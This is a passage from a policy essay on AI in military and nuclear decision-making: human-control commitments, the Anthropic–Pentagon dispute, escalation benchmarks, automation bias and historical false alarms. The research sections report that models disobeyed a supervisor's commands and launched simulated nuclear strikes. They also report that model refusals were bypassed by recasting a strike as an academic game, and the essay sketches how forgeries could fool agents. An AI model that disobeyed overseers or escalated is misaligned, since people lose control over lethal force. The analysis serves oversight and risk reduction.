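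Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it considers human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but Russia has not offered a definition that would restrict its own actions. On nuclear weapons, Russia said in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. In its report, France cited its 2022 promise with Britain and the United States.

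India and Pakistan matter more than the size of their arsenals suggests, because the closest known attempts at catalytic war involved them. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. It also endorsed the 2024 Seoul declaration on military AI, but India, like China, has not (SIPRI 2026). Neither country's statement on nuclear weapons covers a conventional strike across their border, which is how a war between them would probably begin.

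None of these governments has disclosed how it keeps its promise. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, including analyzing large streams of data. That is compatible with the American promise, since people can use the analysis and still make the decisions, but an outsider cannot tell how carefully they check it. The Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle.

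### Votes and treaty talks

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. It called for human control and oversight. Nearly 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained. Such resolutions are not binding. Even if this one were, it dealt with nuclear weapons and would not have limited a conventional or cyber strike.

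The American vote more likely reflects nuclear powers' unwillingness to let other states supervise their command systems, even under a rule they already accept, than opposition to human control. The United States had promised human control in stronger terms in 2022 and would promise it again six months after the vote. Russia's complaint about undefined terms would also apply to this resolution. Whatever their motives, both governments support the principle but were unwilling to let the Assembly turn it into a shared standard.

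At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, the nuclear powers only restated their earlier positions in their national reports. The treaty is also an awkward place for a broader rule, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In 2023, the United States issued a voluntary political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, noted in an article for the Arms Control Association that the draft promised human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

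States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one large military power can block a text. The General Assembly has been more supportive, voting 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but as of July 2026 Just Security judged that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

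A treaty from these talks might help less than its supporters expect, because the talks are mostly about the laws of war, which protect civilians and others whom a weapon might wrongly hit. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says the nuclear risks of autonomous weapons have received noticeably less attention. An agent that destroyed an unmanned radar at night could comply with every rule on protecting civilians and still start a war. A rule to prevent this would have to limit attacks on other states, whether or not anyone was likely to be hurt.

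Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that the major nuclear powers make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Firebreaks are more useful than the commitment against a catalytic plot because they could apply to a conventional attack or cyber intrusion early in a crisis.

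### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can set its own limits on how customers use it. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the dispute became public in February 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, but he said that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. It held that elected leaders and their officers should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a contractor should not have a veto.

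The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

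The security argument has some merit in the case of a catalytic plot. If a company can alter a model after the military has deployed it, someone who infiltrates the company may be able to do the same, and could make an agent more likely to accept a false attack as real. This risk is a reason to deny suppliers remote access, but not to reject a written limit, because a contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier any means of switching the model off. Anthropic told the courts that it had no such means once Claude was running on the government's networks.

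White House policy now covers other companies too. Under the memorandum NSPM-11, national security agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

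### Can a contract hold the limit?

A court can enforce a supplier's contract, unlike a promise between presidents. But the supplier has to know that the customer has broken it, and Anthropic cannot watch what officers do on a classified network. If it did learn of a strike that broke the terms, it could sue or end the contract, but the strike would already have happened.

The government can also switch suppliers. NSPM-11 criticizes dependence on single vendors and orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks broke down. OpenAI says the agreement bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause gives OpenAI a claim if the Pentagon ignores its own rules. However, it may forbid very little, because Directive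 3000.09 requires a suitable design and a review but does not require a person to control each strike.

Training a model to refuse strikes that no person has approved is a stronger limit than a contract, because it works at the moment of the attack and nobody has to detect a breach. But the military can ask for a version without the refusals, or adapt a model that anyone can download. A plotter might also get around the refusals by falsely telling the model that a person has approved the strike.

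Anthropic's limit was too narrow to prevent catalytic war. It covered fully autonomous weapons, and an agent that switches off a foreign radar through a network may not count as one. Foreign governments also could not rely on the limit. China, for example, is not a party to Anthropic's contracts and would have no way to learn that the Pentagon had changed supplier.

A vendor therefore cannot rely on a contract for long to enforce a limit that a government rejects. The dispute may have had more effect on politics. In the following months, several members of Congress introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI, and the Senate committee's draft included much of one of those bills. If a version becomes law, it will bind the Pentagon regardless of which company supplies the model.

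### The acts that no rule reserves for a person

No binding international rule requires a human to approve any of the acts in the table. The UN Charter forbids using force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a state is responsible for what its agents do. But the Charter does not specify who within the state must decide.

| What an agent might do | Published US rule | Published Chinese rule |
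|---|---|---|
| Launch a nuclear weapon | A person must act to carry out the president's decision | The order comes from the Central Military Commission |
| Choose a foreign target and fire at it | Officials approve the type of weapon, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | General principle of human control |
| Choose targets for ordinary missiles | Unclear, because the directive exempts systems that are not weapons | General principle of human control |
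| Disable a foreign system by hacking | Directive 3000.09 does not apply, and other approval rules are mostly secret | No specific rule |
| Enter a foreign network to spy | As for hacking | No specific rule |

Secret rules may be stricter than the published ones. American commanders also work under rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force, and it would be surprising if these let software attack China in peacetime. A secret rule could stop an agent as well as a public one, but it cannot reassure a rival that has just lost a radar, because the rival does not know the rule exists.

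The widest gap is in cyber operations. An agent that enters or disables another state's system is the most plausible way for a third party to start a war through software, and neither country has published a rule requiring a human to decide whether the agent does so. If the cyber exemption were deleted from Directive 3000.09, officials would review the agent before the military fielded it, but they might never hear of the attack itself. The directive would also have to require a named officer's approval before an agent first acts against each foreign state's systems.

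## Do humans judge false alarms better than AI models?

A rule that makes an officer approve each attack is useful only if the officer would refuse some strikes that an agent would otherwise carry out by mistake. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, by showing the same forged attack to AI models and officers and counting how many of each believed it. As indirect evidence, researchers have put models into imaginary nuclear crises and measured how readily people accept a machine's advice, and historians have documented several real false alarms. This evidence shows that people have stopped false alarms when they knew something the warning system did not take into account, but not that they have better judgment than current models.

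### How eight models answered nuclear questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reported how eight AI models answered questions about nuclear policy. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Four of the models were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick) and four were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3).

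Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model advises the state and must pick one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

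The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was being advised and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for about 380,000 answers across all models. The prompts had no correct answers. The main escalation score was the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with each scenario weighted equally.

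That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never chose it. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%), so a model that is usually restrained may still occasionally make the worst choice.

The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

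| Model | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Inconsistency would help someone plotting a catalytic war. Suppose an agent repeatedly given the same forged report decides to attack in one run out of five. A plotter who could trigger five independent runs would get at least one attack about 67% of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. A military that had tested the agent only once would probably have seen it hold fire.

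Which country the model advised mattered more than the added pressure. Averaged across models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that these differences are not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

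Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

### Models as leaders in a simulated crisis

A single question cannot show how a model behaves as a crisis develops. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, therefore ran 21 multi-turn games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

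At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as little as a threat or an alert, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. A military that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge what it would do in a crisis. The deadlines came with different storylines, though, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

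The scoring also encouraged aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded was giving up points. The scoring did not fully reflect what a real leader would lose in a nuclear war. The models' refusal to make even a symbolic concession is still worrying, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of how often they would use nuclear weapons outside the game.

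Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts single answers and the other counts games with many turns. Even so, the gap suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the task, so neither figure would reliably predict how the model would behave as a military agent.

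### Earlier tests and newer models

This line of research began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which five models ran imaginary countries during a crisis. The crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

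Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models. In simulations, some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. When a human must authorize a strike, the officer's judgment matters only if the agent obeys a refusal or a separate lock stops it.

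Models can also change their decisions when a crisis prompt is reworded or just run again, as Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in which an armed state could destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Some recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

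Touchent's set-up also exposed a weakness in the models' safeguards. Several of the nine models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The attackers in the intrusion disclosed in November 2025 similarly passed off a real attack as a defensive exercise.

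### What these simulations leave out

The simulations can show that a model is inconsistent, that time pressure may change its choices, or that its refusals are easy to get around, all of which are good reasons not to give it authority to strike. But researchers cannot use the simulations to estimate how often a deployed agent would start a war, because such an agent would have sensor data, tools, specific orders and perhaps extra training. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system set up this way may behave quite differently from the basic models they tested.

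More importantly, these studies measure how a model responds to a crisis, not whether it can recognize a fake one. In the scenario about the half-destroyed arsenal, the prompt presents the attack as a fact. A sensible response to a suspicious warning would be to ask for another source, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the response options in their study did not include requesting more information.

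The closest thing to a test of false signals is the accident rule in Payne's games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The side that acted knew this was an accident, but its rival saw only the action. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into all-out nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

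The rival in these games was in much the same position as a state attacked by another country's deceived agent. It saw a real attack and had to guess the intention behind it. Some models made the guess harder. After one accident, for example, Claude reasoned that the mistake could give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. But the rule does not test how well a model spots a forgery, because the action the rival saw really happened in the game.

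A better experiment would mix genuine attacks with forged ones and let the player consult other sources before deciding. Researchers would give the same cases to models and officers, then count the forgeries each accepted and the real attacks each dismissed. They would then show officers the forgeries that a model had accepted, along with the model's recommendation, and count how many the officers caught. That figure is *h* in the earlier formula for the chance of war.

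### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in a security setting with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

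Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. It was about 20% among people with the least knowledge, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less.

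Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The task was also difficult for untrained people, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who know they are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to advice, so the experiment is better evidence of when people defer to a machine than of how often a trained officer would defer wrongly.

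In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

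This suggests that training may help, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets had also chosen a military career, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the public did.

A real approval might also be harder than the experiment. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer may see the agent's conclusion first. The wrong advice was random, while a plotter would choose a convincing forgery. The 8.3% also includes only cadets who changed their minds. It leaves out those who wrongly thought an aircraft was hostile and had the AI agree, though an officer in that position would have approved the strike.

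Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so the expected number of easy rounds with AI advice is about 524. The analysis covers 516. The researchers also say their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

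People sometimes reject a machine's correct judgment, so requiring human authorization does not always prevent a mistaken strike. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

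A reliable agent may also make its supervisor less careful. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A plotter would therefore have a better chance of deceiving an officer who has watched an agent be right for a year.

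### Experts and models in the same war game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with AI models in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams.

In the first move, the players advised the president on how to respond to a large group of Chinese militia boats and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed or injured some of the militia, and the players had to deal with China's response. Across both moves, the players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

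GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the boats more often.

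The players in the simulated discussions agreed with each other too easily, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome. A government that replaced its advisers with such a model would lose the disagreement that might expose a bad assumption. But these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may simulate a debate much better.

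Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also gave teams different descriptions of how well its crew had been trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on the experts' choices. The cadets in the aircraft experiment did respond to information about reliability, so expertise in national security may not be enough to make someone a good judge of a machine.

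Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both this game and the study by Rivera and colleagues, also led a series of war games about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports the results from 580 players. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some received a way to attack the other side's. Fear about their own vulnerability encouraged some players to hand launch authority to subordinates or to automate it, but it did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. Players who could attack the other side's system were more likely to plan aggressive strikes against the other side's nuclear forces.

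These results give some support to human judgment, because players who were unsure whether their systems would work did not rush to strike. They also suggest that a government might lose this advantage if a plotter used a well-publicized intrusion to frighten its leaders into automating their response, then triggered that response with a forgery.

### Three false alarms

Real warnings put people under pressures that a game cannot reproduce. Three well-known alarms suggest what helped them.

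| Date | What the warning showed | What caused it | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | A missile from Cuba about to hit Florida | A test tape, running as a satellite came over the horizon | No explosion at the predicted time |
| November 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Training data in the live warning system | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
| September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight on high clouds | The small number of missiles, and later the absence of any on radar |

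The 1962 alarm came on 28 October, the last day of the most dangerous phase of the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The Limits of Safety* (Scott Sagan, 1993) describes how a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba, with impact expected near Tampa within minutes. The North American air defence command learned that the report was false when the impact time passed and nothing exploded. That evidence was independent of the radar, but it came too late for anyone who had to decide before impact. The United States avoided disaster partly because nobody had to fire on the basis of one radar report.

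The 1979 alarm is the closest of the three to a planted deception. On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack, designed to look realistic for military training, appeared on live screens at several American command centres. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the data coming directly from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and called off the alert within minutes. The false data had reached only the displays. If a plotter had forged the sensor data too, the officers would have had much less to check the alarm against.

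In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, recount that a siren sounded, a red screen flashed, and the system gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. He made his judgment before ground radars could have detected any missiles.

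Petrov prevented one dangerous step by not passing the warning on, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have launched a counterattack if he had. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that it probably would have. However, his job was to report warnings to his superiors, who would have had to decide whether to launch and might have waited for radar confirmation.

The case also does not show that a modern AI model would have done worse. The false alarm came from a Soviet warning computer of the early 1980s. A current model with the same information as Petrov might also notice that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. This would be hard to test fairly, because models have been trained on accounts of Petrov and might recognize the story.

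More importantly, we know only the cases that ended well, since a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few people to study it. Three famous cases are also too few to be very reassuring. If people wrongly approved retaliation in one out of every five alarms like these, there would still be about a 51% chance of getting through three without a disaster (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). All three alarms were also accidents rather than deliberate deceptions.

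### The case for better warning software

If machines cause many false alarms, better machines might prevent them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could combine data from satellites, radars and other sources faster than analysts can, compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and spot unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

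This is a strong argument against keeping AI out of warning systems altogether. The 1979 alarm came from a mismatch between the screens and the sensors, which software could probably detect within seconds. But Agahi also points out that a system that is good at detecting a launch may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. Petrov relied on that context.

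Fewer false alarms could also make people less alert to the ones that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces ten false alarms a year and its operators believe one in 100. They then pass on a false alarm about once every ten years. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to one a year, but the operators come to trust the system and believe one in 20, they pass one on about every 20 years, which halves the risk from accidents. But a forgery that gets past the AI now has a one in 20 chance of fooling the operators, up from one in 100. The AI could therefore make accidental war less likely and catalytic war more likely, unless it is also good at catching forgeries.

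A state could get most of the benefit by letting AI block a strike but not start one. An agent that doubts a warning could stop the process and tell the officer why, while an agent that believes a warning would still need the officer's approval. Anyone trying to provoke a strike would then have to fool both the agent and the officer. The state would respond more slowly to a real attack, but that delay is usually acceptable in peacetime.

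### When approval is a real check

The evidence points to four conditions for effective approval, although it supports some of them better than others.

Access to **separate sources** of evidence is the condition with the best support. Officers in 1979 could check the sensors behind the display, and the cadets did well in rounds where they could see the aircraft themselves. An officer should judge the separate evidence before seeing the agent's recommendation, as participants did in the aircraft experiments, because people notice a disagreement with the machine more easily after forming their own view.

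A separate source doesn't help if it reports after the deadline. In the 1962 false alarm, the decisive evidence came only after the missile should have hit.

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but the nine-country survey suggests that a brief introduction to AI could do harm by giving people confidence without much understanding. Officers should practise on forgeries that have already fooled the agent they supervise, because an exercise with only obvious errors would teach them to expect the agent's mistakes to be easy to spot.

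**Freedom to refuse without penalty.** None of the experiments tested the effect of a penalty, since no participant's career depended on the answer. Petrov said that he was reprimanded for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders may treat an AI system's output as a reasoned judgment and shift responsibility for a decision to go to war onto it. An officer who follows the agent can blame it if the strike turns out to be a mistake, but an officer who overrules it bears the responsibility alone. Superiors could reduce this imbalance by requiring reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by promising not to punish a refusal made in good faith, even if the attack turns out to have been real.

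## How much time a human decision takes

An officer who has separate evidence and can safely refuse still needs time to weigh that evidence and decide. Critics of human authorization argue that modern weapons leave too little time, which is true of shooting down a missile that is seconds away but much less true of the strikes that could start a catalytic war.

### The time budget

The time available for a decision is whatever remains after everything else that has to happen before the weapon lands:

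time to decide = time until impact − detection − assessment − sending the order

Assessment here includes briefing the person who decides, and sending the order includes launching the weapon.

The US Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the American launch process for land-based missiles at two minutes and cite an estimate that the president would have at most 12 minutes to decide. These figures imply about 16 minutes for detection and assessment (30 − 2 − 12).

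Other estimates are lower. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Part of the disagreement may be about when an order is complete. According to a 1975 report described by the National Security Archive (2019), American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitudes about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the missiles are safe only at those altitudes, the president has seven minutes to decide instead of 12.

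A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. If detection and assessment still took 16, the budget would be 15 − 16 − 2 = −3 minutes, so the missile would land first even if the president decided instantly. Officers could hurry only by skipping checks. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, explain that the United States wants two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. Radars usually detect a missile later than satellites do, so waiting for them uses up time, but it also means that a plotter would have to fool both kinds of sensor.

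Neighbouring countries have even less time. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan airbase that May was nuclear (The Week, *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan*, 2025). *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats the figure as unverified. A BrahMos covers roughly a kilometre per second, and the base is more than 45 kilometres from Indian-held territory, so the full flight would have taken longer, and Sanaullah was probably counting from when Pakistan detected the missile.

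There is no comparable published figure for a military cyberattack. The closest comes from the AI Security Institute's test, in which the fastest model needed 5 hours 18 minutes to break into a hardened network. If the defenders had noticed the intrusion after two hours, taken an hour to assess it and needed a minute to send an order, they would have had more than two hours left to decide. They would have had no time to decide if they had noticed it only when the attacker began deleting files.

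| Threat | Time until impact | Detection and assessment | Sending the order | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile from Russia | 30 min | 16 min | 2 min | 12 min |
| Submarine-launched missile near the coast | 15 min | 16 min | 2 min | −3 min |
| BrahMos missile at Nur Khan | 30–45 s | 30 s* | 10 s* | −10 to 5 s |
| Cyber intrusion | 5 h 18 min | 3 h* | 1 min* | 2 h 17 min |

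*Invented figure, for illustration.

In the cyber example, faster detection would save far more time than removing the officer. AI might also speed up missile detection. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software to help identify threats. If such software cut detection and assessment of a land-based missile from 16 minutes to 10, the president could have 18 minutes to decide instead of 12. But the military might use the six minutes saved to strike sooner. SIPRI warns that AI may push commanders to react faster even when it is not part of a nuclear system.

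### Intercepting, retaliating and starting a strike

Intercepting an incoming weapon, retaliating for an attack, and starting a strike have very different deadlines, but people often lump them together when they argue about the speed of war.

An interceptor has to launch before the missile lands, so there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. Human approval may not help much either. People were in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down the British Tornado and another friendly aircraft in 2003, but Depp and Scharre say the operators did not fully understand the automated system and were not effectively in control. For these reasons, the self-defence exception lets a commander set the limits beforehand. Congress was stricter about defences against long-range missiles, and in the 1980s it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for them. This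 is more practical with half an hour before impact than with 45 seconds.

Retaliation has no such physical deadline. If a missile has destroyed a radar, striking back within ten minutes will not restore it. States hurry for other reasons, such as fear of losing their own weapons or a wish to prevent the next attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) expected that if an enemy had used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, pressure for an American nuclear response would build over hours or a few days, without a definite deadline. If hundreds of missiles were heading for American silos, the president would have minutes.

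A state that starts a strike chooses when to do it, so it can usually leave time for approval. The main exception is a target that may soon disappear. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its nuclear missile launchers out of their base, after which they would be harder to find. Waiting for approval might then mean losing the chance to hit them. In peacetime, however, the launchers might only be moving for an exercise, and a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war.

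A similar difference appears in the American debate over presidential authority. The president can order nuclear use without anyone else's agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) lists extreme time pressure, which hinders rational thinking, among the concerns about this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service reports general agreement that a president could not consult Congress during a nuclear attack, but some people argue that the president would have time to do so before using nuclear weapons in less extreme circumstances.

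Someone plotting to provoke a war would try to make the first strike look like retaliation. Suppose forged radar tracks show missiles coming from a neighbouring state, and an agent fires at their supposed launch site. The agent's owner believes it is answering an attack, but it has fired first. The forged tracks also create a false deadline for responding. The self-defence exception avoids this trap because it lets the agent fire only at the missiles. If nothing lands, a person will know that before deciding whether to strike the launch site, whereas the agent would have fired without knowing it.

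### Launch on warning

Retaliation becomes almost as urgent as interception if a state plans to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive. The idea emerged with early-warning technology. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House, pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The first American early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive.

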